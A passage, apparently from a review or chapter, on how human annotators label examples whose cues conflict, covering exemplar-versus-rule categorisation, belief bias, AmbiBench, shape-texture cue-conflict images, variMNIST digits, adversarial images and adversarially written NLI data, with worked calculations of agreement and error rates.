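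Thibaut and Gelaes also cut the animals into parts and scattered the parts around the screen. Students still made more errors when the twin was misleading (32% against 17%), so the effect does not depend on the whole animal looking familiar. The researchers conclude that a close visual match is necessary, either between whole animals or between their parts. People are therefore particularly likely to misjudge an example that makes a decisive but inconspicuous change to a familiar item.

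### A model based on remembered examples

The threshold model cannot easily explain these errors, because it compares an item with a summary of the whole category. The spotted, six-legged animal has two of the three typical builder features, so by that comparison it is a builder. In an exemplar model, people instead compare the item with the individual examples they remember. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, gives the probability that someone puts item *i* in category *J* as

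*P*(*J* | *i*) = (sum of *N*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ over the examples in *J*) / (sum of *N*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ over all examples)

Here *N*ⱼ is how often the person saw example *j*, relative to the others, and *s*ᵢⱼ is its similarity to the item. Similarity falls exponentially with the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between them:

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ)

In a simple version, each feature on which the two items differ adds a constant *D* to the distance between them. Nosofsky found that *D* = 2.12 worked well for an experiment in which people learned which of two clubs individuals belonged to. Each difference then multiplies the similarity by exp(−2.12), or 0.12.

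With the same value, the model gives these similarities between the spotted, six-legged animal and the eight practice animals that Thibaut and Gelaes list.

| Practice animals | Number of features that differ from the new animal | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Four diggers | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 0.136 |
| Four builders | 2, 2, 2 and 3 | 0.045 |

The probability of "digger" is 0.136/(0.136 + 0.045), or 75%, although the animal is a builder. The twin alone contributes 0.12 to the total, more than the other seven animals together, because similarity falls so steeply that one close match outweighs several moderate ones. If every animal's parts look distinctive, so that only twins share any, the probability of "digger" rises above 99%. The model can therefore explain why Regehr and Brooks found the effect only with distinctive animals.

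If the person ignores the neck and tail and considers only the three features in the rule, the new animal matches one of the practice builders exactly, and the probability of "builder" rises from 25% to 82%. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017), a study of computer models of this kind of task, points out that an exemplar model with the best possible attention weights would classify the same way as the rule. In these terms, a person who makes the error is still attending to features that the asker wants them to ignore.

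The value of *D* comes from a different task, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. The model also contains no stated rule. People in these experiments had one, and they got about half of the misleading animals right.

### Is it sensible to trust remembered examples?

Noelle, a cognitive scientist, argues that people may have good reasons for preferring examples to rules. Teachers often give rules that are approximate, have exceptions or are wrong. Most categories have members that resemble each other, so the label of a similar example is usually a good guide. Relying on examples may therefore work well outside the laboratory, even though it fails when an experimenter supplies a perfect rule.

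To test part of this argument, Noelle used a model of memory by the psychologist John Anderson. In this model, an ideal memory retrieves whatever is most likely to be needed, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it and on how well it fits the present situation:

*P*(needed | history, situation) = *P*(needed | history) × ∏ [*P*(feature | needed) / *P*(feature)]

The product has one factor for each feature of the situation. Noelle gave the model one memory for the verbal rule and one for each practice animal. Only the animal memories contained visual features that could match the picture on the screen.

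The ideal memory followed the rule perfectly. Even when it retrieved memories at random, weighted by how likely they were to be needed, it made errors on 12% of the misleading animals, compared with 45% for people. Strengthening the links between visual features made the model rely on examples from the start and almost never use the rule, which does not match people's behaviour either.

Noelle then let the model rehearse the four memories it had used most recently. During practice, the model gradually came to rely more on remembered animals than on the rule, and errors on the misleading animals rose to 42%. Anderson had already added rehearsal to explain other findings, but admitted that it was not part of an ideal memory. The test gives Noelle's argument only partial support, because the errors appear only with rehearsal, which the argument does not justify. The model also makes these errors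 by failing to retrieve the rule, but the students in the later experiment had the rule on a sheet of paper, which they may rarely have looked at.

The model explains the result Allen and Brooks found when the animals' features were written in words. When Noelle linked the features named in the rule to those of the animals, as happens when both are words, the model's classifications followed the rule and the interference disappeared.

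If relying on examples is a sensible policy, people should stop when it no longer helps. *Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010) tested people in a situation where it could not help. Under one of the rules, an object needed a curly line on top, a cross in the middle and inverted triangles at the sides to belong to category A. People learned the rule and saw 12 examples that obeyed it, three times each. They then judged 96 new objects, half of which obeyed the rule. Half of the objects that obeyed the rule, and half of those that broke it, resembled the examples in features that the rule did not mention, so anyone who judged by this resemblance alone would have been right only half the time.

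People made errors on only 5% to 9% of the objects, so they were using the rule. But they accepted objects that fit the rule 62 milliseconds faster if the objects also resembled the examples. When the researchers told people after each answer whether they were right, they made fewer errors, but the speed difference was 114 milliseconds and remained in the last block of trials. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the influence of resemblance is mandatory and not under conscious control.

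The simulations in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* support the first part of that conclusion. On each trial, the simulated model chooses between applying the rule and retrieving an example. Without feedback, it roughly matched people's errors and their difference in speed when it used examples on 10% of trials. With feedback, it learned to avoid using examples, and the difference in speed shrank to 34 milliseconds. People may therefore register resemblance even when they apply the rule. If so, the estimate that they copied the twin on a quarter of trials is too simple.

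Allen's results seem to contradict the claim about control. When he changed the rule so that earlier experience misled people about nearly all the animals, they could stop relying on resemblance. People may be able to suppress a cue when it is almost always wrong, but not when it is merely useless. Or they may have controlled their answers but still been delayed. The practical difference is large, because an error rate of 45% affects labels, while a delay of a tenth of a second does not.

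Von Helversen and colleagues (2014) found that irrelevant resemblance can also affect judgments of people. Participants rated job applicants and had enough information to do so accurately by following a rule. They mostly followed the rule, but still rated applicants higher when their faces resembled those of successful former employees than when they resembled those of unsuccessful ones.

### Rules that people already know

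Sometimes people already know the relevant rule without being told it. In *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization*, Rips (1989) asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, too large for an American quarter and small for a pizza. People tended to say it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that pizzas can be almost any size, whereas quarters are all the same size.

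Rips also described a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to chemical waste. People rated it as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. But in Hampton's zebra experiment, most people classified the animal by its new appearance. The details of such stories evidently affect people's judgments, so neither result shows that people generally put origin above appearance or the reverse.

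Smith and Sloman (1994), in *Similarity- versus Rule-Based Categorization*, found Rips's result with objects like the quarter only when people had to think aloud. People who simply gave an answer tended to choose the category that the object resembled more. Adding a detail typical of the fixed category, such as a silver colour, also moved answers towards the quarter.

Asking annotators to explain their answers may therefore lead them to use a rule, but it does not always make them agree more. In the study by Hampton and colleagues, students who talked through their plans agreed no better as a result. The results may differ because almost everyone knows the same decisive fact about coins, while nobody knows such a fact about rugs. Explaining can bring out a rule that people share, but people who have no shared rule may invent different ones.

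### Logic and belief

Studies of reasoning test a similar conflict using verbal arguments instead of misleading animals. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The conclusion's actual truth does not affect validity, but people find it hard to ignore. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) varied validity and believability separately in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. This table gives the share of conclusions people accepted.

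| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One invalid argument has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but does not follow, because the premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. People rarely accepted an argument of the same form when its conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich.

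When logic and belief agreed, people gave the right answer about 90% of the time. When the two conflicted, accuracy was 56% for valid arguments and 29% for invalid ones. Taking a majority vote would lower the second figure. If five people judge an argument independently and each has a 29% chance of being right, the majority will be right 15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argue that a believable conclusion shifts people's criterion, making them readier to say "valid", without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Others hold that belief affects the reasoning itself, for example because people look harder for flaws in a conclusion they doubt. If Dube and colleagues are right, asking people which of two equally believable arguments is valid should avoid much of the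 problem, since they would apply the same criterion to both.

The result also limits what one can conclude from Allen's experiment with written lists. Putting the features into words removed the influence of a particular remembered picture, but beliefs about the subject can still affect how people judge a written description.

### When people have to infer the rule

Someone who cannot state the rule may hope that people will infer it from a few labelled examples. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with AmbiBench, a set of six simple tasks for people and language models. Each task is to label sentences X or Y according to one feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an animal or whether it mentions an outdoor location.

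The tasks come in pairs, and every sentence can be sorted by either feature of its pair. "The duck is in the canyon" contains both an animal and an outdoor location, so if it is labeled X, the reader cannot tell which feature the label depends on. Like the blue square, "The duck is in the museum" would settle the question, because it contains an animal but not an outdoor location.

In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues had people and models label 20 sentences in a row and showed them the right answer after each. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has a 50% chance of revealing which feature determines the label. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after *n* sentences is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6% after five. They compared the people and models with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples reveal the correct feature and then makes no mistakes.

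The ideal learner did considerably better than both people and models, which is some evidence that people do not extract all the information in a conflict example even when they see its correct label. Tenenbaum argues that generalising by rule and by similarity are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every hypothesis that fits the examples. But a person may not keep track of two hypotheses through 20 sentences, as an ideal learner would. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness and lapses of attention may have lowered the human scores, though most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task and did not seem to be guessing.

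The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the people. Most of the other models were worse than people or about the same. These results date from 2022, and OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 in early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the old scores can't be used to judge how well a machine can now infer a task. The comparison is still useful because it shows that human performance was not the upper limit on this kind of inference, even then.

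Tamkin and colleagues also gave an older model, davinci, extra training on 272 sets of examples from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 when both features varied within each training set. When only one feature varied, there was nothing to disambiguate, and the training did not help.

People did much better when they had a clear instruction. In a second experiment, they saw two labelled sentences that did not show which feature determined the label, then labelled a third. When the instruction named the feature, they made no errors on five of the six tasks. By contrast, the students who had the builder rule in front of them still misclassified 45% of the misleading animals. The AmbiBench rules are easier to follow because they involve one feature instead of three, both the examples and the instruction are in words, and two examples give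 people little chance to form a habit.

When the instruction no longer named the feature, accuracy on most tasks was about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The exception was a task that depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, as in "may not be in the film studio". People got every answer right, although they could not have learned from the instruction or the two examples that negation was what counted. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially salient. The other feature in that pair was whether the sentence contained a proper noun. If people sort by negation whenever they can, someone who wanted them to sort by proper nouns but didn't say so would get confident, unanimous and wrong labels for every sentence where the two features conflict.

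## Images built so that visual cues conflict

Pictures can produce the same kind of unanimity as the negation sentences. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures from 16 categories, including cat, bottle, airplane and clock. Bottles have no obvious texture of their own, so the researchers used photographs of many bottles side by side. Each combination of a shape category and a texture category appears in five images, for a total of 1,280. Shape and texture conflict in 1,200 of these and come from the same category in the other 80.

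Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to interrupt processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The researchers also tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image classifier, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. Shape made up only 17% to 43% of the CNNs' matching answers, and texture made up the rest.

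Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The people told to ignore texture and go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore shape and go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias. They typically took 942 milliseconds to answer, compared with about 828 in the other two groups, which suggests that they were trying to follow the instruction and found it hard.

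Nobody in the first group made a mistake, because nobody had told them which cue should count. But if the asker wanted to sort pictures by material, the intended label for the cat with elephant skin would be "elephant", and nearly all the matching labels would be wrong, however closely the annotators agreed. Naming the cue helped much less here than in AmbiBench. The result is closer to the one for builders and diggers, where people often judged by resemblance even when they had been given a rule.

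Such labels can change what a classifier learns. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of the ImageNet photographs with those of random paintings and kept the original labels. A classifier trained on these images gave shape answers 81% of the time, up from 22%.

Another 32 people also favoured shape in images made without style transfer. These images were silhouettes filled with texture, such as the outline of one object with the surface of another. Geirhos and colleagues consider this result harder to interpret because the two cues are less clearly separate.

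### Could people recognise the textures?

The 95.9% figure leaves out answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise, for people as well as classifiers. A percentage calculated this way cannot show whether someone saw both cues and preferred shape or could only make out the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary classifiers. One recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and the other recognises 80% and 20%, yet both have a shape bias of 80%.

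Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the original images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement among them, measured by a version of kappa for many annotators, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People in the original study had recognised almost all of the texture photographs, so the textures became hard to recognise only after style transfer had applied them to other objects.

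To estimate roughly how much of the preference for shape this could explain, suppose people recognise the two cues independently, at the rates Kim and colleagues found, and are equally likely to choose either when they recognise both. They would recognise only the shape in 45% of images, only the texture in 9%, and both in 33%. Shape would then account for 71% of the answers that match either cue. If people always chose shape when they recognised both, it would account for 89%.

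The observed 95.9% is well above 71%, which suggests that people did prefer shape. But it is also above 89%, so a preference cannot be the whole explanation. The textures were probably even harder to recognise when the images were shown for only 200 milliseconds. If the short exposure had cut texture recognition to about 5%, people who chose at random whenever they recognised both cues would have produced the observed figure without any preference. That would be an extreme drop, but the original results cannot rule it out because the experiment did not require anyone to name both cues.

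The same doubt applies to the group told to use texture. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, but some of these people may instead have looked for the texture, failed to recognise it and fallen back on the shape. The difference matters to whoever is asking for the judgments, because clearer images would help these people but not those who cannot ignore the shape.

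Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the experiment's design:

- The texture images also contain colour and pieces of shape, such as recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture.
- The icons on the answer buttons were silhouettes, which may have steered people towards shape when they were unsure which cue to use.

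Stray pieces of chair and a textured background both make the texture category easier to recognise, so they could help to explain why the classifiers preferred texture. They cannot explain why people preferred shape, because they should have drawn people away from the shape answer. The silhouettes are a more serious problem for the human result, because someone who has a second and a half to search a grid of outlines may well match by outline, even if told to use texture.

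Repeating the experiment with written labels would show how much the icons contributed. Burgert and colleagues used written labels and a "not clear" button in a study of 20 people, but they removed cues from photographs instead of setting cues in conflict. Accuracy fell most when they shuffled small patches of the picture, which destroys local shape, though people still kept 76% of their original accuracy. Removing texture or colour reduced accuracy less. People therefore rely heavily on shape even without silhouettes to prompt them, but the study does not show which cue they choose when shape and texture disagree.

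Kim and colleagues also built a new set of images that show one cue at a time. They chose some categories for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and others for their textures, such as strawberries. In a survey of 66 people, average accuracy was 99% for shapes and 87% for textures. These images contain no conflict, so they cannot replace the originals as a test of which cue people prefer. They could be a useful preliminary check, since an annotator who cannot name a texture on its own is unlikely to recognize it on the body of a cat.

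### Digits that classifiers dispute

Each of Geirhos's conflict images has two definite answers, one for each cue. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images that may have no definite answer, such as a digit somewhere between a 3 and a 5. They used five classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For half the images, they looked for digits that left one classifier undecided between two answers, and for the other half, digits that two classifiers confidently read differently. Asking a person about a digit of the second kind is a contrastive query.

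Images made to confuse classifiers often look like noise to people, and some early learning systems requested labels for digits that nobody could read. Wei and colleagues avoided this by using an image generator trained on handwriting. They also asked people whether each of 20,000 trial images was a digit, then trained a filter on the answers to reject images people would not consider digits.

In the main experiment, 400 people each labelled 500 images online, with no time limit. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who got less than 70% of the check questions right. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. The researchers call this dataset variMNIST.

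They sorted the images by how people's answers were divided between the two digits that the image was meant to resemble.

| Outcome | Share choosing either target digit | Share choosing the less popular target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least 80% | At least 10% |
| Bias | At least 80% | Less than 10% |
| Failure | Less than 80% | Any |

These names reflect the study's aim, which was to make people disagree. For someone who wants a usable label, "bias" is the best outcome, because most people chose the same digit. Success and bias together made up nearly 80% of the images. The success rate varied widely by digit pair, from above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9 to below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

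People gave nearly unanimous answers to about half of the images, so images that confuse classifiers don't always confuse people. When two classifiers disagreed, people tended to agree with the better one. They chose the digit predicted by either of two convolutional networks, VGG and CORnet, nearly 60% of the time, but the digit predicted by a much simpler logistic regression only about 20% of the time. The logistic regression was also the least accurate on ordinary digits, at 93% compared with 97% to 99% for the others. Some classifiers therefore disagree only because one of them is worse, and people can often resolve these disagreements.

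Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had used the same idea in 2020. They generated "controversial stimuli", images that different classifiers label differently, to compare the classifiers as models of human perception. This comparison requires people to give meaningful answers where the classifiers disagree. According to Wei and colleagues, these earlier images affected classifiers strongly but people only a little. However, they also describe images made by earlier methods as often hard to recognise, and people's answers about images they cannot recognise do not show which classifier is the better model.

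### Slips and real disagreement

Each variMNIST image received about six answers, which is too few to distinguish real disagreement from careless mistakes. If each person has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key on a clear image, all six will answer correctly with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. About 26% of clear images would therefore get at least one wrong answer and look disputed.

One mistaken answer out of six is 17%, above the 10% threshold, so a single mistake can make a clear image count as a success. The definition of success gives some protection because the mistaken answer must be the other target digit. If mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, this happens to about 3% of clear images. The figure could be higher because people are probably more likely to choose a wrong digit that the image resembles. The check questions did not remove everyone who was careless,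 because a person who got three out of ten wrong could stay in the study.

However, slips are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. People disagreed at least a little on more than half of the images, and if the images were all clear, people would have to slip about 11% of the time to produce that much disagreement. People also took longer on the images they disagreed about more (a correlation of 0.55), which suggests that they found these images hard.

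The best evidence that people's disagreement depends on the image, rather than on random slips, comes from training the classifier VGG on their answers. Before this training, VGG's uncertainty about an image had almost no relation to how much people disagreed about it, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Afterwards the correlation was 0.74. Random slips fall on clear and unclear images alike, so a classifier could not predict them from the image.

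### Do the differences between people last?

The digit study included no retest, so it cannot directly separate people who waver from people with settled but different readings.

Wei and colleagues have indirect evidence instead. They trained classifiers on the whole group's answers, then trained a separate copy further on each person's answers. The individual versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the group version on answers held back from training. Accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people, and most of the gain was on images that people disagreed about.

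If people only wavered at random, their past answers would not help predict their later ones. The gain suggests that some of the disagreement comes from personal habits, such as reading any digit with a slanted stem as a 7. The 5 points probably understate these differences, because a few hundred answers give little information about how someone reads each of the 45 possible pairs of digits. But all the answers came from a single session, so the habits may have been short-lived.

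A second experiment tested whether the habits carried over to a new round of images. Eighteen people each labelled 500 digits in a laboratory. Wei and colleagues fitted a classifier to each person, then used pairs of classifiers to generate digits that the two people should read differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 5. These images split a pair between the two target digits only 3 percentage points more often than variMNIST images did. But when a pair did split, the split was in the predicted direction 12 points more often.

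The people's habits therefore lasted into the second round and applied to images they had never seen. This limits how much replacing annotators or adding more of them can help. A label on a disputed digit may depend on who is in the group, even if every member is careful and consistent.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to facial expressions. They generated faces on a classifier's boundary between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear, and showed each face for 200 milliseconds. They kept data from 66 of 100 participants, a total of 22,450 answers on 1,678 images.

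This gave them about 13 answers per image. They also set a higher threshold for success, requiring each of the two target emotions to receive more than 25% of the answers and the two together more than 60%. With 13 answers, an emotion needs at least four to pass 25%. If people make careless errors 5% of the time, a clear image will get four or more wrong answers only about 0.3% of the time, so carelessness is very unlikely to produce a success. But the chance of at least one wrong answer rises to 49%. Collecting more answers therefore makes a count of images with any disagreement less informative, unless the threshold rises too.

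Success and bias again accounted for nearly 80% of the images. For two of the three types of classifier, versions fitted to individuals predicted their answers about 3 points better than the group version did, and for the third type they did 1 point better. People therefore differ in how they judge faces as well as digits, though the measured gain is smaller for faces. No further information could settle a disagreement about one of these faces, because they are computer-generated and don't show a real person's feelings.

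### What a longer look changes

Geirhos and colleagues showed images only briefly to make the comparison with classifiers fairer, because longer viewing lets the brain do further processing that these classifiers lack. Someone who wants good labels has no reason to limit viewing time in this way.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how much a short time limit can reduce accuracy in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made images of 51 everyday objects from three-dimensional models, some upright and some rotated into positions people rarely see. The rotated objects are closer to atypical members than to cue conflicts, since an upside-down violin is still plainly a violin once recognised. Every image has a correct label because the researchers know what each object is. People chose between two names for each image.

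| Viewing time | Correct for upright objects | Correct for unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Guessing between two names is right half the time, so these figures overstate how often people recognise objects after a short glimpse. If people either recognise an object or guess, the share they recognise is twice their accuracy minus 100%. For unusual poses, that share is about 40% after 40 milliseconds, 77% after 150 milliseconds and 98% with no time limit. People with no limit took only two seconds on average to answer.

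Longer viewing may not fully explain the last improvement. In the unlimited test, the two names were on the screen with the image, so people could check each name against what they saw. They had also glimpsed the same images earlier, although Ollikka and colleagues expect this made a negligible difference. Neither problem affects the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because only the viewing time changed.

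A longer look might therefore help people recognise the textures in Geirhos's images. It may help less when people recognise both cues and choose the wrong one, just as resemblance still misled Allen's participants when they took longer.

### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. The picture's obvious subject conflicts with a faint pattern that points the classifier to something else. People seem to ignore the pattern, but *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) found that it can affect them when they see the image for only 63 to 71 milliseconds.

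In one test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane that the researchers had altered to make classifiers label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer that matched the alteration more often than they would have by chance. In another test, the correct answer was available, and people made more mistakes on altered images than on images with the same alteration applied upside down, so the alteration did more than make the pictures harder to see.

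Elsayed and colleagues say that the changes generally do not affect people who have no time limit. Their evidence for this is weak, because they mainly invite readers to look at the examples, and their data on longer viewing come from an email survey of 13 people.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested the claim more thoroughly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). When asked to tell cats from dogs with no time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that the alterations may have hidden useful details in some of the altered images.

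The researchers then tried much smaller alterations. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a particular thing. Some questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In one experiment with 389 people, the researchers had altered one version towards the category in the question and the other towards a different category. With the smallest alteration, which changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A classifier that had not been used to make the images chose that version 85% of the time.

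A bias of two percentage points hardly matters for a single label, but a majority vote can magnify it, as with the invalid syllogisms. If each person independently has a 52% chance of choosing the altered version, most people in a group of 101 will choose it about 66% of the time, and most in a group of 1,001 about 90%. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person can be reliable across a population.

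This effect appeared when people had almost nothing else to judge by, because both versions showed the same omelette. When the researchers asked what a single picture showed, people made relatively few errors, even with alterations eight times as large. The risk is therefore greatest when people compare two nearly identical examples.

### Answers that depend on the options

People's apparent agreement about strange images can also depend on the answers they can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict how a classifier would label images made to fool it, including some that looked like television static. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to classifiers' labels.

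Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute this. They found that agreement between people and classifiers was weak and varied widely across people and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people used a superficial feature such as colour to choose among a few options. When they controlled for the options and the choice of images, agreement dropped to near chance.

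People labeling conflict images can agree on an answer without seeing the object it names, a problem that also arises in the dispute over whether people see what classifiers see. If annotators had to call an orange blur either a basketball or a zebra, most would choose "basketball", and would probably do so again a month later, even if none of them could see a ball. Adding a "neither" button would let them report that they saw neither object.

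## Text examples written or edited to break a correlation

Annotators can read every word of a short text, whereas they may fail to recognise elephant skin on the outline of a cat. A writer can also choose a label first and write or edit a text to fit it. Because the intended label is recorded, other people can check it by labelling the text themselves.

Many studies of this kind use natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a person or a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it has the same words as the first sentence.

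Both pairs come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), which treats word overlap as a shortcut feature. MNLI is a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, with hypotheses written by crowd workers. In its training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 89% of them are labeled "entailment". A model can therefore do well on such pairs by looking for shared words, without working out who paid whom.

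### Sentences built from templates

To find out whether models did this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. They wrote 30 templates and filled each with different nouns and verbs. Inferring entailment from shared words gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't entail them.

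HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the researchers often found it unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. For example, "The actor helped the judge" is neutral given "The judge helped the actor", since each may have helped the other, but people usually assume that the help went one way, which makes it a contradiction. Merging the two labels removed a source of disagreement unrelated to word overlap.

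Crowd workers gave the intended label 76% of the time. Three linguists who had not heard of the project gave it 97% of the time, so nearly all the intended labels seem to be correct, and most of the other labels crowd workers gave were mistakes.

The 76% comes from the more careful half of the participants. Each of 200 people judged 57 pairs from HANS and ten very easy ones, such as a sentence followed by itself. McCoy and colleagues dropped the 105 people who got any of the easy pairs wrong. Those people had spent 4.2 seconds on each pair, while the rest had spent 8.9. The rule is strict, because someone who gets each easy pair right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of being dropped. But it uses only the easy pairs, so it doesn't favour any particular answer to the HANS pairs.

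### Changing a text as little as possible

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit negative film reviews to make them positive and positive ones to make them negative, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Shortcut features in the original therefore tend to remain after the edit, when they match the wrong label. For example, "romantic" tends to appear in positive original reviews and "horror" in negative ones, so turning a negative review of a horror film into a positive one creates an example whose features conflict.

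Two workers edited each review. Both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. This overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest. People can evidently agree on what a review should mean overall without agreeing on which words have to change.

The unedited words give only weak hints about the original label. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the original reviews and trained five classifiers on the rest, three reached 58% to 60% accuracy on intact reviews, and the other two did no better than guessing. The unedited words therefore influence a reader's judgment much less than a cat-shaped outline influences a viewer's.

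The researchers read every edited review themselves and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. For NLI, they took 2,500 pairs from SNLI, an older collection based on photo captions. Workers edited the premise and, separately, the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels, which gave four edited versions of each pair. Three other workers checked each version, and the researchers settled cases where the three disagreed.

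The researchers kept an original pair only if all four of its edited versions were valid, which led them to discard about 9% of the data. One invalid edit removed all four versions, so between 2% and 9% of the edits failed, depending on how much the failures clustered on the same pairs. This error rate is low, but it doesn't show that the checkers agreed, because a version that split them two to one could stay in the data if the researchers found it valid.

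In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe a contrast set as a small group of variants of one test example, most of which have a different label from the original. One edit to a film review changes the viewer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and from feeling "quite sick by the end" to feeling "quite happy", but keeps the remark that the newspaper gave the film a bad review. They prefer that experts write the variants rather than crowd workers, ideally the people who designed the dataset, because the distinctions that matter can be hard to explain to anyone else.

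Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets. Most variants took one to three minutes each to make, but those for a grammar task took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences could change in the right way and still sound natural. Even expert edits can leave a text with conflicting cues. For example, a glowing review rewritten as a negative one still credits the film with "real freedom of speech".

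### Sentences written to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. The workers could see the model's answer after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. They earned a bonus if the model was wrong and other people confirmed their label.

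Two checkers labelled each hypothesis for which the model's label differed from the writer's, and a third voted if they disagreed. Over three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.5% of all examples. Two checkers confirmed the writer's label on 9.5% of all examples, or about half of the model's apparent mistakes.

The unconfirmed examples are only 9% of the total, so this doesn't mean that the writers mislabelled half of what they wrote. Suppose that writers mislabel 9% of their examples, and that the model appears to be wrong on all of these because it gives the label a careful reader would. If the model really is wrong on another 9.5%, about half of its apparent mistakes are the writers'. Selecting examples because a model disagrees with their labels can therefore produce a set with a much higher rate of human error than the full collection. The true rate of bad labels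 could be higher than 9%, because nobody checked the examples where the model agreed with the writer.

Nie and colleagues discarded examples the checkers could not agree on. If two checkers agreed on a label different from the writer's, the example went only into the training data. The development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and evaluate models, contain only examples whose label two checkers confirmed.

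On those two sets, kappa was between 0.68 and 0.72. Checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, almost the same as the 85.8% for SNLI. Judgments on the adversarial examples look as reliable as those on ordinary ones, but only after the researchers removed the examples that would have lowered the figures.

The effect of discarding is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose that checkers ignore the text and pick one of the three labels at random. Out of every 27 examples, they will on average confirm seven:

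- In three, both of the first two checkers happen to pick the writer's label.
- In four, only one of them does, and the third checker then picks it too.

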